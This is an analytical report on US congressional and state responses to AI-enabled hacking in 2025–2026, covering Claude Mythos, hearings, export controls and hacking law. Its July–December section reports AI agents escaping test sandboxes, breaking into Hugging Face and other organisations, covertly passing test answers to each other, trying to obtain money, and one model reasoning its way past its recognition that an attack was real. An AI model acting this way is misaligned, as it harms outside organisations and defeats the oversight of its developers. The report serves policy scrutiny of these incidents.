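California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, a requirement close to the disclosure that Graham supported in his testimony. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident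 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

This sounds like the duty that was missing when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, but the law would probably not require a developer to report a similar campaign to California today. Its narrow definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also includes some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or the model deceives its developer. Anthropic reported a handful of successful data thefts and no injuries, and human operators had approved the important steps.

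The reports are also confidential. The state can publish summaries, but members of Congress would not automatically learn the details of an incident.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, later in December 2025. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed the original bill in June 2025, so the hearing did not prompt this law either.

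Meanwhile, the Trump administration was trying to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for proposing that Congress adopt a national framework that would override conflicting state rules.

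McIver told the subcommittees that the order would overturn state rules deemed burdensome. That was its aim, but a President cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. In July 2025, the Senate had rejected one such override, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

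Coates was reasonably concerned about a patchwork of state rules, especially since a company might have to report the same incident to several governments on different deadlines. A single federal rule could solve that problem. But if the administration defeated the state laws before Congress passed a replacement, developers would have fewer reporting duties than they have now, and the rules would be further from Magaziner's baseline than they were when he proposed it.

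### Chinese models inside American software

Coates was worried about American companies that build Chinese models into their products. He told Carter that research by the security company CrowdStrike had found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. Coates allowed that this might be an unintended effect of the training data, but the software's buyer would get less secure code either way.

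He wanted software suppliers to name the AI models in their products, and where those models came from, in a bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components. Some suppliers already provide one for ordinary software. In January 2026, however, the White House budget office loosened federal purchasing rules. It withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to certify that they had followed secure development practices, and left each agency to decide whether to ask for a bill of materials.

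Congress took up the wider subject in 2026. On 20 November, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight (freely downloadable) models in consumer platforms. House Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), described an investigation into the models' origins, data and training, and how companies worldwide acquire them. The two committees also examined whether Chinese developers might have used unauthorised distillation.

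This overlaps with what Coates had told Garbarino's committee eleven months earlier, but the two chairmen did not trace the inquiry back to him. They dated its start to April 2026, when the committees sent letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The investigation lasted about seven months, which gave the committees far more time to establish facts than a hearing of two and a half hours.

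The chairmen's committees also looked at whether American policy on open-weight models was good enough to spare companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A hospital or a bank could learn from a bill of materials that its software contained a Chinese model, but that would not give the supplier an affordable alternative. Anthropic and other sellers of proprietary models would benefit if Congress discouraged the use of Chinese models, so members should treat these companies' advice on the subject with some care.

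The report does not require anyone to disclose anything. Congress would have to pass a law to give private suppliers the disclosure duty that Coates wanted.

### Ogles's working group and the unanswered question about DHS

Ogles promised to contact each witness personally about an outside working group that would report back to Congress. All four witnesses answered written questions in 2026, and none mentioned such a group, according to the record published by the House Homeland Security Committee. But Zervigon wrote that he looked forward to "continued work" with the committee's staff, so the committee had kept in touch with at least one witness.

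Garbarino's private roundtables with technology executives in the spring of 2026 may have served some of the same purposes, but he ran them as chairman of the full committee, while Ogles had described an outside group.

Graham also offered to follow up with Brecheen about which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic. Brecheen had wanted to thank the officials involved. The committee printed no such reply with the hearing, though Graham may have answered privately.

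## April to June 2026: closed briefings and a second hearing after Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first. Ogles later said there were roughly 50 of them, all large companies. Nobody had reported an attack carried out with Mythos, so members of Congress were now reacting to what hackers might do with such a model, rather than to a known attack as in late 2025.

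Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write working attack code and help non-experts find serious flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were unrepaired on the day of the announcement, according to a letter to the White House released by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). Anthropic therefore had good reason to keep the details secret, but members again had to rely largely on the company's description of its own product.

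Some evidence about Mythos came from outside Anthropic. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs the software security company Corridor, told Congress in June that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that it credited Mythos with finding. An earlier Claude model had found 22. Mozilla can check whether a reported flaw in its own browser is real, so its figure is better evidence than anything the public had about GTG-1002's victims. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, reported only one new vulnerability, which suggests that some programs had far fewer flaws left for Mythos to find.

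### What members and staff heard in private

On 22 April, researchers from the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated "jailbroken" AI models (models with their safeguards bypassed) behind closed doors for all House members, according to a Politico article that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) republished. Ogles said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind", Axios reported.

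The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the committee's staff rather than its members. OpenAI had chosen to release its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users in tiers. An unnamed committee aide told Axios that the sessions covered the risks to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Both companies confirmed the briefings, but neither disclosed what it told the staff.

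Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live in a separate session for members on 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* cited a report by The Hill that Graham, the company's witness in December, led the session with a colleague from its national security policy team. No attendance list appears to be public, but Thompson, Ogles and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, by then the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee, missed the session.

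Almost everything known about the discussion comes from unnamed sources. A committee aide said the demonstration had reinforced how urgent it was to give federal defenders the most advanced American models. A second person told CyberScoop that members of both parties had focused on keeping America's lead in computing power. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), which also quoted a second person, reported that members had also discussed safeguards and the risks to water systems.

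Members also asked which federal agencies were using Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly had it, but CISA did not have full access. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some uses of Claude, and members wanted to know whether that dispute was affecting other agencies. Neither news outlet reported Anthropic's answers.

The committee had a sound reason to hold the demonstration in private, because Anthropic could not safely show the model attacking unpatched software on a public webcast. A company can also discuss foreign hackers in detail in a classified session. But much of what members reportedly asked on 13 May was not sensitive, including the ordinary oversight question of whether CISA can use a tool that would help it protect federal networks. The committee could have published a short summary of the answer. Without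 one, the public cannot compare what Anthropic told members with what happened later, and members who missed the session had to rely on staff or colleagues for an account of it.

### The letter of 13 May

On the day of the demonstration, 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led the letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signers, but the signed letter has 35 names. Cairncross was leading the administration's response to the new models, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

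The signers feared that AI would find flaws faster than people could repair them. For each flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the right company and write a fix, which every user must then install. They asked Cairncross to bring agencies and industry together to do seven things:

1. Plan how to receive large numbers of AI-generated reports, confirm them, remove duplicates, rank them by severity and protect any attack code they contain.
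2. Identify the software that many other products depend on, without publishing a "target map" for adversaries.
3. Encourage AI developers to give open-source maintainers early access at little or no cost, and help operators of critical infrastructure test and install fixes.
4. Decide which findings to publish, which to share only with affected companies or vetted defenders, and which to keep in government channels.
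5. Set up a voluntary system of early access for vetted defenders, with rules for revoking it, and make sure that CISA is included.
6. Watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, measure what it costs a model to find each useful flaw, and brief Congress promptly.
7. Identify legal barriers that Congress should remove, possibly by updating the 2015 information-sharing law, and say whether the government has enough authority to patch a system without its owner's consent in an emergency.

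They wanted CISA to lead the repair work. They asked for a staff briefing by 12 June and a written reply by 27 June.

The signers said precisely what a plan should contain but asked few questions about what had already happened. They mentioned reports that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside supplier and that the White House had opposed Anthropic's proposal to widen access, but they did not ask Cairncross to confirm either report. They also did not repeat the questions about the 2025 espionage campaign that Hassan and Ernst had sent him in December.

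No reply appears to be public, though Cairncross's office may have briefed staff in private. The administration did act on the subject of the first request on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with Cairncross and other officials. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the clearinghouse launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive reports of flaws and rank them.

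This is close to what the signers wanted, but there is no public evidence that they caused it. The White House was already considering executive action when they wrote, and it did not mention their letter when it announced Gold Eagle. It put the Treasury in charge, with CISA in support, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, whereas the signers had wanted CISA to lead and the Treasury to be consulted. Experts said in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

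### The hearing of 4 June

Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee held its hearing two days after Trump signed the order. Hendrix (2026) published an unofficial transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The witnesses were Cable; Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group. Only two Republicans, Ogles and Vince Fong, and two Democrats, Ramirez and Magaziner, asked questions.

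#### Voluntary or compulsory vetting

Magaziner said Anthropic had done "the right thing" by warning the government and giving defenders a head start, but another developer might sell a similar model to the highest bidder. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that the new order let the government examine advanced models before release only if developers agreed, and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Magaziner thought this left the country "crossing our fingers", and asked whether vetting should be mandatory.

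Cable preferred the voluntary approach. He argued that defenders gain more from wide access than from restrictions, and that models anyone can download were only a couple of months behind the best ones. Magaziner replied that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws they had not known about. Even a few months' head start is valuable to a bank in that position, so restrictions can be useful even if they only delay wider access for a short time. The administration did not rely on voluntary cooperation for long. Later that month it used export controls against Mythos and a related model, as the Office of Rep. Liccardo noted.

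Magaziner also asked which agency should do the vetting. He understood that the order gave the Treasury the main role, while draft legislation would give it to the Commerce Department. Meserole praised the testing expertise at CAISI, which is part of Commerce, but did not say that it should be in charge. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, objected to the Treasury leading the clearinghouse. He argued that the work belonged to CISA and that the Treasury lacked the expertise, but he also said CISA had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025.

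#### Repairing the flaws

Cable said software makers had fixed only 6 percent of the more than 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them from its work with Mythos. His figure was from 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, so some makers had probably had little time to fix them. It still supports the concern in the 13 May letter that repairs would fall behind.

He wanted Congress to fund a multi-billion-dollar non-profit to maintain open-source software and rewrite critical parts of it. Developers could use "memory-safe" programming languages, which prevent some of the most common flaws. He also wanted federal agencies and contractors to use AI coding tools with security checks. His company, Corridor, sells such checks and would benefit from this proposal. According to its data, 13 percent of the code changes that AI agents made contained vulnerabilities.

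Fong asked how a rural hospital or water district could keep up with thousands of reported flaws. Cable mostly talked about making software safer before it is sold, which would not help a hospital install this month's patches. When Ogles asked a similar question, Joyce proposed cybersecurity grants to pay for expertise and tools.

#### Attackers who did not need Mythos

Joyce told the subcommittee that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the first such case Google had confirmed. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could use it on a mass scale. The attackers did not have access to the newest models, but she said weaker ones were enough when combined with a good "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools. Restricting Mythos could therefore remove only part of the danger.

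Joyce's written statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), also described a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents against technology companies in Asia. The agents could map a target and choose between hacking tools on their own. This was similar to what Anthropic had reported about GTG-1002. It did not confirm the earlier campaign, but it was the sort of evidence from outside Anthropic that Congress had lacked in 2025. No member asked Joyce about it.

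Meserole (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best models would score 87 percent on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of the year, and Mythos scored 93. The test measures programming, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking, but he also listed AI systems that had been finding unknown flaws since 2024. He concluded that policymakers needed better information from industry.

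He advised building on existing channels to provide it, instead of creating new ones. Graham had asked Congress to set up formal channels, so Anthropic and the head of its industry body gave Congress different advice. Meserole also wanted clearer antitrust guidance. The Forum's members had discussed how to detect unauthorised distillation of their models, but fear of antitrust law had kept them from discussing how to stop it. Ogles invited all the witnesses to send him proposals for reform.

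#### The civil-liberties objection

Guariglia warned that the government might use its early access to AI models to find software flaws and keep them secret for spying. The NSA had kept a flaw known as EternalBlue secret for this purpose, and other hackers later exploited it. In his written statement, Guariglia argued that AI makes secrecy less worthwhile because others are more likely to find the same flaw. He wanted the government to commit to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them. He also feared that the administration would give the best security tools to companies it favoured.

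Members asked Guariglia mostly about surveillance. Ramirez and Ogles raised Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect communications, including some involving Americans, without individual warrants. Guariglia said that AI would make this material easier to search, and he wanted Congress to require a warrant before agents could search it for a particular American. Nobody asked him about secret flaws, so he brought them up again in his closing remarks.

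Ramirez said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Guariglia had written that developers should be free to release models without the government's permission, and that better protection for government systems could address the new security risks. Neither of them discussed this disagreement aloud. EFF's position was closer to Cable's than to that of Ramirez, the Democrat who questioned Guariglia most.

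Ramirez also asked him who would be legally responsible if an AI agent protecting a city's water system made a mistake and shut it down. He did not know, and he was not sure what recourse residents would have. It was a good question, but she did not ask the three industry witnesses, whose companies or members build AI agents.

### How the hearing compared with December's

Members asked 22 questions in June, counted by the same method as for the December hearing. Ogles asked eight, Ramirez six, and Fong and Magaziner four each.

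| | 17 December 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced subject | Quantum computing, AI and cloud computing | AI and cybersecurity |
| Members who asked questions | 8 | 4 |
| Questions | 47 | 22 |
| Questions about a particular attack or incident | 4 | 0 |
| Most frequent subjects | Cyber threats and defence in general (7) | Vetting of new models (4), surveillance (4) |
| Developer of the model at issue | Anthropic testified | Anthropic did not testify |

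The June hearing was narrower, and almost every question concerned AI. Members were more specific about policy, asking whether vetting should be compulsory, which agency should do it and who would be liable for an agent's mistakes. They were less specific about facts and did not ask, for example, how unauthorised users had reportedly reached Mythos or how Anthropic had chosen the companies that could use it.

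Anthropic was best placed to answer both questions, but it had no witness at the hearing. Google is also a frontier developer, but Joyce could not speak for a competitor. Meserole represented a group that Anthropic belonged to, but he declined to advocate particular policies and told Fong that he could not speak about how models are developed. Graham had shown Mythos to members of the full committee three weeks earlier, so the company was willing to talk to Congress in private. The committee did not say in its account of the hearing whether it had invited Anthropic to testify in public.

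That account, the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), quoted Ogles, Joyce, Meserole and Cable at length and stressed American leadership in AI. It left out everything Magaziner, Ramirez and Guariglia said, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the argument over compulsory vetting. No federal official testified. Thompson had written in December that he hoped to question CISA officials soon, and in June he was still asking for a hearing with them.

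## July to December 2026: agents that broke into systems without an attacker

In the 2025 campaign, a foreign group chose the targets and directed Claude Code against them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. The developers had set up the tests, started the agents and kept the logs, so members of Congress now had to ask about the developers' conduct as well as a customer's misuse of a product.

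### The break-ins during testing

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their cybersecurity safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed test environment with one restricted link to the outside, according to the law firm briefing *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The models escaped on 9 July. Two days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

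That disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it reported that three models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into three organisations. CFO Dive identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

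Meta and Google later each said that one of their models had hacked another company. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, in May OpenAI agents had taken over RubyGems, a platform for programmers, and a wiki in Germany, and had used them to pass test answers to one another. OpenAI had not disclosed either incident before outside researchers found it, and probably had no legal duty to. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) also reports a breach of an Australian government health website in about September.

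Most of the details still came from the developers, but Congress had more to compare them with than in 2025, when none of GTG-1002's victims had spoken publicly. Hugging Face described its own break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it, so OpenAI did not control whether the public found out.

### Calls for hearings and briefings

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote on X. She called for hearings once Congress returned from its summer break, and for a vote on the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced a week earlier with the California Republican Jay Obernolte and other members. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had proposed a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security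 order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm.

On 3 August the House's cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026). A briefing would give the public less to check than the open hearing to which the House Homeland Security Committee invited Amodei in 2025.

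Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation. In September he questioned the FBI director, Kash Patel, who called the attacks "the new frontier". Patel suggested that the FBI would focus on people who build models to commit crimes, according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Under that approach, the FBI would have little interest in a developer whose test went wrong.

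### Casar's letters to Anthropic

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter to Dario Amodei on 10 August that asked detailed questions about Anthropic's three incidents and requested the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including:

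- how often in the past year a model that Anthropic was using internally had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone;
- which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach;
- which models, tests and dates the review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones;
- whether anyone had warned the company of the risk;
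- what tasks the models had received, and what their recorded reasoning contained;
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came to succeeding;
- when staff had to report an incident to the company's leaders, the organisations affected and the government.

Casar was right to ask whether there had been other incidents. By late September, MIT Technology Review was counting four at Anthropic.

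Anthropic had some reason not to publish the logs, because publishing them could identify victims or help someone repeat the attacks. But that does not explain why it didn't give a count of other escapes or describe its rules for reporting them. It could also have offered to show the logs to members of Congress in private.

The reply showed that the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and that Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar concluded that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

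By comparison, Graham had told the House that Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that Anthropic was monitoring its customers' activity more closely than the records of its own tests.

Casar also quoted Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's reasoning, which said the model had "correctly identified" that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The misconfiguration that left the internet connection open made the attack possible, but it doesn't fully explain the attack, because the model went ahead after identifying that risk.

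Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. He replied that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. Anthropic had already agreed to an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Casar asked it to publish the findings in full.

In his second letter, Casar used OpenAI's disclosures to press Anthropic further. OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August, acknowledging that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May but that nobody had escalated the matter. It had also isolated the research model at the centre of the incident and postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before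 23 July, and whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training.

He set a deadline of 15 September but had no power to enforce it. His questions were still far more specific than the House chairmen's letter to Amodei in November 2025. The written answer was incomplete, but it gave Congress the month of the first break-in and the length of the delay.

### The export-control action and the senators' letter

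While House members were questioning the developers, five senators questioned the government, mainly about an action the Commerce Department had taken in June, before the break-ins became public.

On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls completely. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

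The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. The senators wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", meaning someone had found a limited way around a model's safeguards.

Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly signed the letter, dated 3 August and released by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). They addressed it to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, Cairncross. Cairncross had already received letters about AI and hacking in December 2025 and May 2026, and neither appears to have had a public reply.

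The senators accepted that the government might have had a good reason to act. They objected that nobody outside the negotiations could tell what standard it had applied. Their nine questions asked:

1. What process and standards does the administration use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
2. Which laws does it rely on, and will it use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States?
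3. Which agencies and officials make the decisions?
4. Can independent experts take part in testing models?
5. How can a company challenge a restriction?
6. How will officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk?
7. What authority do they have to ask for changes to a model, and how do they record such requests?
8. How will they avoid disrupting legitimate users?
9. Could the restrictions push customers towards Chinese models?

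They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which gave officials less excuse to withhold the whole answer as secret. None of the offices immediately responded to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*.

The senators' argument about China was weaker than their complaint about secrecy. They noted that a Chinese AI developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices rise for many reasons. They also wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its break-in because American models refused to help. Those refusals show that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but the senators gave no evidence that government pressure had caused them.

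The senators described the Hugging Face attack as a dramatic example of the risks but did not ask how it happened. Fifteen state attorneys general did question OpenAI about it.

Two other senators, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, were more concerned with testing and defence. In October they urged the administration to set federal safety standards and test more rigorously whether models can escape a sandbox (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wrote again on 17 November, to Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence. They warned that AI can find and help exploit weaknesses faster than many organisations can respond, because installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop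 defensive AI cyber systems*).

### Whether existing hacking law applies

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, provides for civil and criminal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). Among other things, it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised.

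GTG-1002's operators would have met that requirement easily, since they chose the victims and approved the attacks. The 2026 cases are harder because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had asked the agents to break into an outside organisation, as *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explained. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

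A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee took up the problem on 30 September. The witnesses listed on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page included the president of METR, the head of the AI testing group Apollo Research, an executive from the security company Dragos and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident, the result would read like an indictment with the defendant's own confession. His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but also the gap in the law, because no employee had done those things.

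Cohen and colleagues suggested that prosecutors might use the part of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argued that a developer might be reckless if it switched off safeguards, told a capable model to exploit software flaws and left it with a connection to the outside. But recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

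They cited two court decisions in support. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 another court let a case proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. But in both cases people had deliberately sent software to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their models inside a test.

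Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Two days later, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) covered an appeals court ruling on AI agents. According to its headline, an agent cannot violate the hacking law, "But You Might". If so, liability would depend on what the people behind the agent knew and intended.

The companies know more about the risk than they did in July. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it had not known what its models might do. Each new case will strengthen this argument, but it supports a claim of carelessness better than one of intent, because a company can know that an accident is likely without wanting it to happen.

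Some lawmakers wanted to change the statute. Hawley suggested making AI developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Mills reported in October that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, who had called for urgent regulation after the 2025 campaign, had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Johnson's later coverage mentions Hawley's suggestion but no such bill, so Mills's report should be read with some caution. Bailey doubted that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are meant to apply equally to any technology.

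### The House Oversight hearing of 2 December

The House Oversight Committee's subcommittees on cybersecurity and on economic growth and regulation held a joint hearing on 2 December 2026, almost a year after Graham's testimony. The title on the committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) page referred to "AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents", so the subject was much narrower than that of Graham's hearing, which covered quantum computing, AI and the cloud.

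The witnesses included Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards; Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours lighter regulation; Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank; and Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks. None of the four worked for a frontier developer or a federal agency, so they could not tell members what had happened inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

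#### The case for compulsory testing and reports

Plummer told members that Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies themselves". She wanted developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release and to report serious incidents to federal regulators. She also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to check that safeguards work and to track how fast development is moving inside the companies.

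Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, focused on how developers secure their own systems. He said a company with gaps in those systems could not excuse itself by calling its models "too strong or unpredictable to control". His point addresses a gap in Plummer's proposal. The July break-ins took place during tests of hacking ability, so a law requiring more such tests could also create more chances for a model to escape. Congress would need to regulate how developers contain their models during tests, as well as whether they test them.

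A reporting requirement could have forced OpenAI to disclose the May incidents once it knew of them, instead of leaving outside researchers to find them. It would not have brought Anthropic's April break-in to light any sooner, because the company did not know about it. To uncover incidents like that one, the rules would also have to require developers to look for them.

Leiserson pointed out that CISA had not yet put into effect the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires certain victims to report attacks. Until it did, he said, the government might receive reports only "in some soda straw way". But two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed anything to report, which is a good reason to require reports from developers too.

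#### The case for using existing law

Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee on economic growth, said the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know where those laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He also asked how useful a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then.

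His first question was reasonable, and the CFAA supplies part of the answer. The law probably does not cover an agent that breaks into a system without instructions, and the head of the FBI has shown little interest in such cases. It also lets victims sue, but Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. State laws on AI safety mostly apply to much greater harm. Under existing law, a serious break-in can therefore have no consequences, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

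Burlison's objection about speed is strongest against detailed technical rules, because a rule that named particular tests or models could soon be out of date. A requirement to tell the government within a few days when a model has broken into someone else's network would stay useful much longer.

Chilson rejected the idea that AI systems had simply gone "rogue", since people had "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives" and supervised the tests. He argued that the law could require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they did not. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wanted the agency to examine developers' security under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

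Chilson's proposal avoids the main difficulty with the CFAA, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to hack anyone. But the FTC usually acts after harm has occurred, and it can't investigate a case until it learns of it, so the proposal would work better with the reporting duty that Plummer wanted.

Chilson and Plummer disagreed less than the hearing's party divisions suggest. Chilson acknowledged that if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks from frontier AI could be the solution. Both would hold the companies responsible, but Plummer wanted to set the requirements before the next incident, while Chilson preferred to start with general duties and enforce them.

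Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested that private organisations might need to take the lead in strengthening safeguards. Rubin said that defenders had more data than people could examine without help, and needed AI that could find and stop attacks by itself. Leiserson wanted the government to help organisations that could not afford to respond.

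The two main press accounts gave different impressions of where Congress was heading. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) began with members indicating that existing law might be enough, while *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) began with Democrats promising new rules. Both describe part of the hearing accurately, since Burlison and Frost wanted different things. Only OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, though Johnson wrote that Anthropic's had too.

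### What Democrats promised for January

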